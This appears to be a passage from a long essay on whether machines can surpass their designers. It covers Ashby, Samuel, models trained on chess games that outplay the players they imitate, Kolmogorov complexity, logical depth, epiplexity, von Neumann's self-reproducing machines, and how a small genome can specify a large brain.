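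Turing also answered people who said that machines never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He was right that this is a mistake, since we can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. But surprise is poor evidence of intelligence, because a program can be unpredictable without being good at anything. For example, Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn to predict its replies.

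Turing's more useful suggestion was to write a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would be much simpler than an adult's, and then educate it. He proposed this after estimating how long it would take to program an adult mind directly. He thought a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass as human in a typed conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people like him would need about fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away.

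Nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

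Turing's child machine suggests an answer to Lovelace. The experimenter only has to judge which of two machines learns better, and people can do that without knowing everything the better one will learn. But the experimenter is intelligent, so the child machine can't show what an unintelligent process could do.

Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number given. He remarked that a child who had to discover the words of a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Natural selection has a similar limit, set by the number of deaths. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught a child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

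### Ashby's chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked this question in a 1952 article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" According to the introduction to a later collection of his papers, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he cared about the answer because the argument from design relies on the supposedly self-evident claim that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby thought this claim was false.

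Suppose a mediocre chess player builds a machine and gives it the rules he plays by. One rule might be never to give up the queen for a lesser piece. This is usually good advice, but it excludes the rare queen sacrifice that wins the game. He can't tell the machine when to make an exception, because if he knew, he would be a better player. The machine may sometimes beat him because it never gets tired, but it will never play the moves that his rules exclude.

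Ashby's solution was to get the moves from a source that doesn't depend on what the designer knows. A random source, such as a noisy vacuum tube, will sometimes produce the queen sacrifice. It will produce terrible moves far more often, so the machine also needs a way to choose. It can play many games, varying its way of playing at random, and keep the variations that win. The designer then only needs to know how to tell who has won, which a beginner can learn in an afternoon.

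When Ashby presented this argument at a conference in 1952, the engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that noise adds no information. They reasoned that if a random source contains no information about chess, connecting one to a machine can't be what makes the machine a better player.

Random noise contains no information about chess, but the machine also has the results of its games, which do. Each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so its result supplies at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. Ten thousand games can therefore supply at most about 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes. The machine uses this information to select the good possibilities from those the random source generates. Selection adds information to a genome in the same way, with mutation producing variants and the environment affecting which ones survive and reproduce.

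The introduction to Ashby's papers concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information. A defender of the adequacy principle might welcome this, because it puts the extra skill back into the total cause. But it matters what the environment contains. A machine that learned by playing against masters might have got its skill from them. If it learned by playing only against itself, as AlphaZero later did, its environment was little more than the rules of chess, which contain no skill at playing.

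### A small choice that sets off a larger one

Ashby extended the argument to problems of every kind in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He held that solving a problem always means selecting from a set of possibilities, and that producing the possibilities is easy. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits are enough to specify the equation. An air molecule turns left or right when it collides with others, and we can read its turns as binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce false equations, as does a child who is doodling. Once the child has learned some mathematics, she becomes more selective and produces less,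 because she stops writing the false equations.

Ashby used a steam engine to explain how a machine could select better than its designer. A stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running because he uses only a little energy to lift coal into the furnace, and the coal releases much more. This seems to refute the claim, which a medieval engineer might have made, that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in, although energy is conserved at every stage. Ashby argued that a designer can similarly make a small selection that sets off a much larger one.

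He gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. The man chooses Green, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 15.6. So a one-bit selection has led to a 15.6-bit selection of the same number.

This shows that the size of a selection depends on what one is selecting from, but the man contributed more than one bit. He could hesitate between Brown and Green only because he already knew their names, so his memory had supplied the 14.6 bits needed to narrow 50,000 subscribers down to two.

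Ashby's example of a gardener sieving stones from soil is more convincing. If she has four sieves, choosing one takes two bits. When she shakes it, every stone either falls through or stays, so sorting a thousand stones can involve up to a thousand bits of selection. She never had those bits in her memory, because she never measured the stones. The sieve and the size of each stone determined where it went.

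Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four needles and four boxes of electrical components that affected one another. If the needles were not steady at the centre, the machine changed the conditions inside the boxes, using a table of random numbers that gave about 300,000 combinations. A bystander could change the settings however he liked, and the machine would search until it found a combination that steadied the needles at the centre again. The homeostat was hardly intelligent, since all it did was centre four needles, but it found solutions that Ashby had not worked out beforehand.

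A machine that works by trial and error might take far too long to solve a serious problem. Ashby imagined one with a thousand components, each of which can have any of a hundred values. If the machine has to test whole combinations, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, of them, and testing them all at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. But if it can find the right value of each component separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at the same rate. Dawkins's program was quick for the same reason.

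So the method is practical only for problems that the machine can divide up, at least partly. Ashby wanted to use it on a whole society, to find an organisation that would keep unemployment below 100,000 and violent crimes below ten a week. He thought social and economic systems often divide into fairly independent parts, but admitted that nobody had explored this properly.

He also noted that evolution would have been far slower if small changes did not usually have small effects. In chess, however, moving a rook one square can turn a winning position into a losing one, so he thought chess might be a misleading test of a mechanical brain.

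### Wiener and Samuel

By 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. He reported that year that eight or ten hours of play were enough for such a program to become better at the game than the person who wrote it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that someone has not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he explained how game-playing programs can learn. The programmer lists the factors that matter, such as how many pieces a player has lost and how freely the rest can move, and gives each one a weight. From time to time the program stops playing and goes through the record of past games to find the weights that would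 best match the games it won. It then plays with the new weights. Wiener said that people who had played against these programs found them original, both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

He also acknowledged that the list of factors was fixed, and that the programs were clumsy at the end of a game because they used the same strategy throughout. So much of the checkers knowledge in the machine came from people, but the programmer did not supply the weights that made it a better player than he was.

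Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. In an extract on Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was writing about intentions, so his remark is consistent with the fact that his own program could beat him. The program had only got better at winning, which was what he wanted from it. If the remark also covers skill, it is false in the ordinary sense of "put in", because he could not have put in skill that he didn't have. It is true only if "put in" includes everything that eventually follows from the program and the games it plays, but then it is as trivial as the scholastic doctrine that a cause contains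 its effects "virtually".

Wiener worried mainly about control. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but he thought this could happen too late to stop it. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still considered these fears largely unjustified and called them an "almost paranoid obsession". But he said Wiener had underestimated computers in 1952 by thinking they would always be far less complex than the brain. Neither man disputed that a learning program could outplay its programmer.

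### Learning from weaker players

Samuel's program learned from winning and losing. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that a machine could surpass people just by imitating them, though it is harder to see how. They trained three models on human chess games from the website Lichess, which gives players a rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and the third on games by players up to 1500.

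The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. Nobody told them the rules, the players' ratings or which moves were good, or showed them the board. Zhang and colleagues then had each model play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although elsewhere Zhang and colleagues give about 1450 for the first. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93 per cent of the points against one rated 1000, so the first model was much stronger than any of the players it had learned from. The third model did not get beyond 1500.

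The results depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players did in that position. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best of those players, assuming that they all face the same positions and contribute equally. Its choices are then an average of theirs, so its results are too, and that average can't be higher than the best player's results. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always makes its most probable move, which amounts to letting the players vote on every move.

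A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, however many there are.

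Weak chess players play many reasonable moves and then lose because of a blunder. If they blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets many votes. The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

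Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its sources because better players differ less in their moves, which leaves fewer errors for voting to remove. They found less variety in the stronger groups' games, but could measure it only in common positions, mostly near the beginning or end of a game. Another possible explanation is that 1500 was the highest rating a model of that size could reach without seeing the board, since all three models finished at about the same strength.

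The experiment shows that an imitator can be better than everyone it imitates. But the model only combined what the players already knew. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

In the follow-up *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how inaccurate the sources can be. They invented a world of fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and was wrong about the rest. When they trained a language model on the writings of 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, it answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This was possible because, on a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common.

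Voting doesn't help when people share the same misconceptions, as real people often do. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way to outdo every source, which works if people write mostly about what they know. A model trained on the writings of lawyers and cryptographers can then learn law mainly from the lawyers and cryptography mainly from the cryptographers. It will learn more than any one writer knows, but only things that at least one of them already knew.

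The third way could produce answers that none of the sources had. One expert might know which town a woman was born in, and another which country the town is in. If nobody knows which country she was born in, a vote can't settle it. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model that favours simple patterns may learn to put the two facts together, because that is simpler than memorising every combination.

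### When the pupil was already strong

Another well-known experiment looks similar but doesn't support the same conclusion. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a weak language model, about as capable as GPT-2, answer a set of questions. Its answers were often wrong, but when the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on them, GPT-4 did better than the weak model. They call this effect weak-to-strong generalisation.

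They measured how much of the gap between the two models this training recovered. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and GPT-4 would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, then a score of 70 per cent after this training recovers half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half.

But GPT-4 had already learned from an enormous amount of text before it was trained on the weak model's answers. Those answers mainly showed it which task to do, and the abilities it used for that task did not come from the weak model. The chess models, by contrast, had learned only from the games of weaker players. Abreu and colleagues did start with a model already trained on a good deal of text, but the facts they used were fictional, so it could not have known them beforehand.

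### A proof from January 2026

Some machines have now solved problems that nobody had solved before. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions. One of them, number 728 in an online collection, is whether *a*! × *b*! can divide *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)! infinitely often when *a* + *b* is larger than *n* by a certain margin. (The exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) In January 2026, Kevin Barreto gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Together, the two systems proved that the answer is yes.

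Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the proof passed that check. Nat Sothanaphan then rewrote it as ordinary mathematics so that people could follow it. Lean has the same role here as checkmate in Ashby's machine, because it can reject a bad proof without being able to find a good one.

The check guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement is what Erdős meant. His wording was loose, and the people who run the collection had to work out the intended question. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the result was in the spirit of the problem and had not been proved before, as far as anyone knew, but he noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

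Nobody at OpenAI or Harmonic had published a solution, but few people had worked on the problem, so someone there might have been able to find one. The language model had also learned from the writings of many mathematicians, some of whom know far more about factorials than the people who built it.

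## Whether a simple program can produce something more complex than itself

One version of the adequacy principle is a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the results themselves can print them.

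The theorem is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Here x is an object such as a number or a text, and K(x) is its complexity. The procedure f turns x into f(x), and K(f) is the length of the shortest program that carries out f. The constant c, which is the same for every x and f, is the length of the few extra instructions that run the program for x and pass the result to f. Joining these pieces gives a program that outputs f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than their combined length. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program can begin with a translator.

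For example, let x be the number one million and f a procedure that calculates that many digits of pi. Writing out the digits takes about 3.3 million bits, at log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per digit. But a program can specify the number one million in about 30 bits, and 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, are plenty for a program that calculates pi. So although the million digits look random, their complexity is at most about 4,030 bits plus the constant.

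A computer can therefore turn something short into something long, but it can't add more complexity than its program has. Descartes held that the total cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. Similarly, the program and its input together have at least as much complexity as the output, apart from the constant.

The limit on what a simple program can produce is less of a problem for evolution than it seems, because chance can add any amount of complexity. A child typically has about 60 new mutations. Specifying one position among the 6 billion letters in the two copies of the genome takes about 32 bits, so the mutations add well over a thousand bits of complexity that neither parent had, though almost none of it benefits the child.

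Even without chance, a simple program can include complex strings among its outputs. A few lines of code can print every string of zeros and ones in order of length. Given enough time, the program will print every book that anyone could write, and most of the long strings it prints are far more complex than it is. The theorem still holds, because a program that outputs just one of these strings has to specify that string's place in the list, which usually takes about as many bits as the string itself. Ashby likewise said of his equation that the hard part is choosing among the possibilities, since producing them is easy.

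### Complexity without ability

Random noise is about as complex as anything of its length can be. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter. A megabyte of noise can't play chess, but it is therefore almost certainly more complex than any chess program that takes up half a megabyte.

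A program with low complexity can also be very capable. A program that looks at every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly, and it could be shorter than a few pages of random letters. But it would not finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. The theorem doesn't account for this, because K measures only a program's length, not its running time.

Even if complexity were what mattered, the theorem would also be hard to use against evolution. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any consistent formal system has a limit such that it can't prove any particular string's complexity is above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in many cases. So nobody could prove that a human brain is too complex for its causes, although they might have good statistical evidence for it, as we do for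 the complexity of coin tosses.

### Logical depth

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett published a measure called logical depth, which takes running time into account. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) defines the logical depth of a string as the shortest time in which any program of almost minimal length can produce it. Bennett allowed programs slightly longer than the shortest one because a few extra bits may make a program much faster.

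A string of a million zeros is shallow, because its program does little besides print it. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because its program already contains the tosses and only has to copy them out. A deep string lies between these extremes. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett, who calls a structure deep if it is "superficially random but subtly redundant". Such a string has a short description, but producing the string from that description requires a lot of computation.

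Bennett proposed depth as a measure of value. A book of astronomical tables, for instance, is valuable mostly because it saves its readers the work of calculating them. His informal example of a deep sequence was the digits of pi. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) notes that these digits are, surprisingly, fairly easy to compute. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years calculating 707 of them by hand and got the last 180 wrong, but a laptop can now calculate a million in about a second.

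Much deeper strings exist, and a short program can produce them. Given a length of n bits and a time limit T, the program runs every program shorter than n bits for T steps, then prints the first n-bit string that none of them printed. There must be such a string, because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are strings of n bits. No program shorter than n bits can produce this string within the time limit, but the program that found it may be very short, since it only needs to contain its instructions and the numbers n and T. It takes enormously long to run, because it has to try up to 2ⁿ programs. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) mentions that Bennett linked the question of whether deep strings can be made efficiently to an unsolved problem about whether computations that need little memory can always be done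 quickly.

Bennett's slow growth law is a version of the adequacy principle for depth. According to the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. So producing a deep object generally needs either another deep object or a long process. Bennett thought the law explains why sterile broth doesn't turn into bacteria overnight, even though life could arise over geological time.

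The intuition behind the adequacy principle is therefore partly right. When something intricate appears quickly, we are right to look for something intricate that it came from, such as the parents of a child. But the law allows the first deep object to come from shallow beginnings given enough time, and evolution has had about four billion years.

Something can have logical depth without being intelligent, as the digits of pi do, since they can't do anything. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) states that logical depth, like Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable.

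### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, shows the difference between complexity and ability. It began with the rules of the game and a learning procedure, both simple to describe. After thousands of hours of computing, it played better than any person, and its network contained megabytes of new numbers. By the theorem, these numbers have hardly any complexity beyond that of the rules, the learning procedure and any random choices made along the way, because anyone who had those could rerun the procedure and get the same network. Finzi and colleagues think that a theory misses something important if it implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

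One argument is that the standard theories of information go wrong by assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out a perfect chess strategy from the rules, so being told the strategy would add no information. A person who knows the rules can't work out the strategy, and would learn a lot from being told it.

Their alternative, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Suppose we want to send someone a set of data in as few bits as possible. We can send a program that predicts the data within a fixed time limit, followed by the details it fails to predict. In the shortest such message, the program's length is the epiplexity, and the expected length of the rest is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to this observer.

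For example, a million tosses of a fair coin take a million bits to send, and no program can shorten the message, so the epiplexity is close to zero. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, a program that uses this bias reduces the rest of the message to about 469,000 bits. The program might take 100 bits, so the epiplexity, or the amount of structure to learn, is at most about 100 bits, and the rest is randomness.

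The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and find the right one. If secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, nobody with a realistic amount of time can distinguish the string from coin tosses. To an observer with limited time, the simple program has created a lot of randomness but nothing the observer can learn.

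### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues then tested whether a simple program could also create structure. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value using only its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, and eight bits can specify any of them.

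The experimenters started with random rows of 64 cells and applied a rule 48 times. They trained language models to predict the last row from the first, and estimated epiplexity from how the models' errors fell during training. The three rules they compared gave very different results.

| Rule | How a cell changes | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | They soon predicted the last row, with little structure to learn and little randomness left |
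| 30 | It takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | They made no progress, so the result was all randomness and no structure |
| 54 | It switches if at least one neighbour is 1 | They improved slowly and kept improving, with much structure and some randomness |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because it only shifts the pattern along the row and inverts it. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model that learns how they behave can predict a good deal without working through all 48 steps. Nobody wrote these patterns into the rule. The three programs were equally short and ran for equally long, but only one produced much worth learning.

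The structure a model learns from data depends on how much computation it can do. In a further experiment with rule 54, one kind of model could work through the rows in between. With little computing power, it did worse than a model that predicted the last row directly. Above a certain amount, it suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned the rule itself and no longer needed information about travelling patterns. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crises, from which a risk model may learn a lot unless it has the simulator's code.

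Epiplexity takes the learner's limitations into account, which makes it closer to intelligence than a measure that ignores them, because every agent has limitations and most goals have deadlines. A chess player who needs a trillion years to find the best move will lose on time. This is a reply to the objection that epiplexity measures only the learner's limitations and that the program has therefore created nothing.

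Epiplexity measures only how much there is to learn, not whether it is useful, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. It also had higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder format were better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that the additional structure can be useful, though it is a single comparison.

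The estimates are also rough. Nobody can search all possible programs, so the experimenters used neural networks instead, and their quicker method typically gave figures several times higher than their more rigorous one. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Epiplexity therefore has no upper limit, but the proof guarantees only a modest amount of structure even in very long data.

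### Strategies that the source never used

A learner may also need abilities that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name just before a detective story reveals it, a reader has to solve the crime. The author didn't have to solve it, because she could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

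They built a simple version of this. A program uses a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols will follow each of the others to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, then hides part of the table. A model that sees the whole table only has to look up the probabilities. If some are missing, it has to estimate them by counting which symbols have followed which so far, while still looking up the others. The models learned to do both, although the program that generated the sequences never estimated anything. The estimated epiplexity was higher when the models saw part of the table than when they saw all or none of it.

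In a harder version, the experimenters applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, hid some of the starting cells, and had a model predict the result. The computing power needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as we would expect if the model had to consider every way of filling them in. So a short program can produce a problem that takes a longer program to solve. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit to how much longer the second program may need to be, but they have not proved it.

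People had designed the networks and the training procedure, so the models didn't get these strategies from the data alone. But the training procedure contained no instructions for counting symbols in a sequence, just as natural selection contains no instructions for building an eye.

### What computation cannot find out

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, emphasise what computation can't do. They rely on a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

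I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

M is some unknown mechanism in the world, D is the learner's observations, B is its background knowledge, and Y is whatever it concludes from them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits one thing gives us about another. The theorem means that a learner's conclusions can't contain more information about the mechanism than its observations and background knowledge did. For example, a learner can't work out the melting point of tin from the rules of chess alone.

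Zenil and colleagues agree that computation can make information easier to use. Suppose we want to know the position of the only 1 in a list of eight digits, the rest of which are 0. The list contains all three bits of the answer. Someone who has time to read only the first four digits has an even chance of finding the 1 and learning all three bits. Otherwise she learns only that it is in the second half, which is one bit. She gets two bits on average, but with more time she would get all three from the same list.

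The two papers' claims about AlphaZero are therefore compatible. Everything it learned about chess follows from the rules, so it needed no further observations, but it needed a great deal of computation to work out the consequences. Zenil and colleagues add that self-play is less of a closed system than it looks, because training changes the program but not the rules or the definition of a win.

Finzi and colleagues say computation creates information, while Zenil and colleagues say it gives access to information that was already there. Part of this disagreement is about words, because each group is right about a different quantity. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" for both quantities, but distinguishes information about the environment from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

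The more serious disagreement is about what a system can learn just by being trained to predict data. Finzi and colleagues think this training can lead a system to discover strategies and patterns that played no part in producing the data. Zenil and colleagues reply that it rewards a model only for matching the data. Different mechanisms can produce the same data, so a good match doesn't show that the model has found the right one. If a model learns only from its predecessor's output, the best it can do by this standard is to copy its predecessor exactly. Zenil and colleagues conclude that steady improvement needs an independent test, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

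Both claims can be true, since a model may learn a great deal that nobody put in the data and still be wrong about what produced the data. Zenil and colleagues also accept that neural networks can learn algorithms. Their argument is a problem for a system that only imitates itself, but natural selection includes an independent test, because organisms that don't suit their surroundings die.

### Machines that build machines

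In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann approached the question by considering reproduction. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations their descendants have become more complicated. A machine tool, however, is usually more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a threshold of complexity below which each generation is simpler than the last and above which it need not be.

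If a machine needed a complete plan of itself to build a copy, the plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end, because the plan is part of the machine. *From Idea to Reality* explains how von Neumann avoided this. His machine follows the plan as instructions for building and also copies it without interpreting it, so the plan doesn't have to describe itself.

Von Neumann's machine has four parts. A builds any machine from a description, B copies any description, C controls the other two, and D does the machine's other work. The machine also carries a description of all four parts. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes a version with just the first three parts, in which B makes three copies of the description. A uses up one to build the new machine, the new machine receives the second, and the parent keeps the third so it can reproduce again. Cells turned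 out to do something similar, since they read DNA to make proteins and also copy it without reading it.

If a random change affects the description of D, the parent builds an offspring with a different D and gives it the changed description, so later generations inherit the change. Changes to A, B or C are riskier because the offspring may be unable to reproduce. *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* reports that von Neumann credited B with making greater complexity possible, because B can copy the description of any machine, however complicated. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* gives a more abstract theory, in which most entities that generate others produce descendants less able to do so, unless the original entities are above a threshold.

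Von Neumann's design shows that a parent doesn't have to be as complex as its offspring, but it doesn't explain where a better description would come from. If it comes from random changes, something has to select the good ones. In 1964 the mathematician John Myhill proved that an endless line of machines can improve from one generation to the next without random changes or selection.

Each of Myhill's machines proves theorems from a list of axioms, and each builds an offspring that can prove everything its parent can and more. One way to do this relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The parent copies its own design and adds an axiom stating that the parent's axioms are consistent. If the first machine's axioms are true, so is the added one, and the offspring can therefore prove a truth that its parent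 can't. The offspring then builds its own offspring in the same way.

This is compatible with the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. The design of the first machine and the number one million are enough to specify the millionth machine, so the millionth is at most slightly more complex than the first. Yet it can prove a million more of these statements. An adequacy principle for the ability to prove theorems is therefore false if it applies to each parent separately. A defender could still say that the total cause includes Myhill, who understood why the added axioms were true.

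The improvement is also very narrow. The offspring is no quicker or more inventive than its parent, and it gains only one more axiom of a kind its parent could already write. Someone could instead have built a single machine that works through the whole line and uses every axiom its members add. That machine could prove more than any member of the line, and its program would be hardly longer than the first member's.

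## How a small genome can specify a large brain

Von Neumann's machine carries a complete description of its own parts, but a fertilised egg doesn't have nearly enough DNA to list every connection between neurons in the brain that will grow from it.

### The count

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which can hold 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, at two bits per base pair. Much of this probably has little effect on the body. To estimate how much matters, biologists look for sequences that have changed less than they would have by chance, since selection must have been removing mutations there. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that selection currently maintains about 8.2 per cent of the human genome. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, estimated at least 10.7 per cent. These estimates correspond to about 64 megabytes and at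 least 83 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain.

Suppose the genome had to list the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and identify the neuron on the receiving side of each. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36 bits, so the whole list would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 450 terabytes. This is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and over five million times what the part under selection can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador does almost the same calculation in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). He describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small, although his figures give a ratio of only about half a million.

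The number of neurons hardly affects the result, because identifying one takes about 36 bits anywhere in Goriely's range of 61 to 99 billion. Ten times as many synapses, however, would make the list ten times as long. The list also leaves out synapse strengths, which would take a few more bits each.

Other assumptions make the list longer than necessary. It records the order of each neuron's synapses, and leaving that out would save about nine bits per synapse. It also allows any neuron to connect to any other, though most connections in the brain are short. If each neuron could connect to only 10,000 others, identifying one would take about 13 bits. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would be 16,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

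Listing every connection in a mouse brain would take about 10 terabytes. The most important assumption behind that figure, as *Constructive connectomics* points out, is that the wiring could follow any pattern at all. No embryo could grow most of those patterns. If every neuron in a huge grid connects to its four nearest neighbours, one sentence describes the wiring completely, however long the list of connections would be.

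So the genome must contain rules for building a brain rather than a list of its connections. For very small brains, counting bits doesn't show which of the two the genome contains. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect to which needs only 302², or about 91,000, bits. Its genome of about 100 million base pairs could hold two thousand copies of that table.

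### Rules for wiring

The rules have to do more than produce a regular pattern, because many animals are born with particular skills. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues) describes oldfield mice, which dig long burrows with an emergency exit. Oldfield pups raised from birth by deer mice, which dig simpler burrows, still grow up to dig the long kind. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers blocked all activity in the neurons of developing fish. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond to what they saw, so they can't have learned this by practice.

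Some wiring rules depend on cell type. Neurons of different types have different genes switched on, and one rule can apply to all the neurons of a type. Other rules depend on chemical gradients, which are gradual changes in a substance's concentration across a tissue. A growing axon, the long fibre through which a neuron sends signals, can follow a gradient towards its target. In chicks and mice, for example, axons from one side of the retina carry more of a certain receptor than axons from the other side. The part of the brain where they end has a gradient of a molecule that repels axons carrying this receptor, so the axons with the most receptor stop where there is least of the molecule. This helps keep the axons in the same order as the points in the eye they came from.

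Neurons can also recognise one another by molecules on their surfaces. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and turned their eyes upside down. After the nerves grew back, the newts behaved as if they saw the world upside down. The axons had apparently returned to their old places in the brain, even though this was no longer useful. Sperry proposed that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels.

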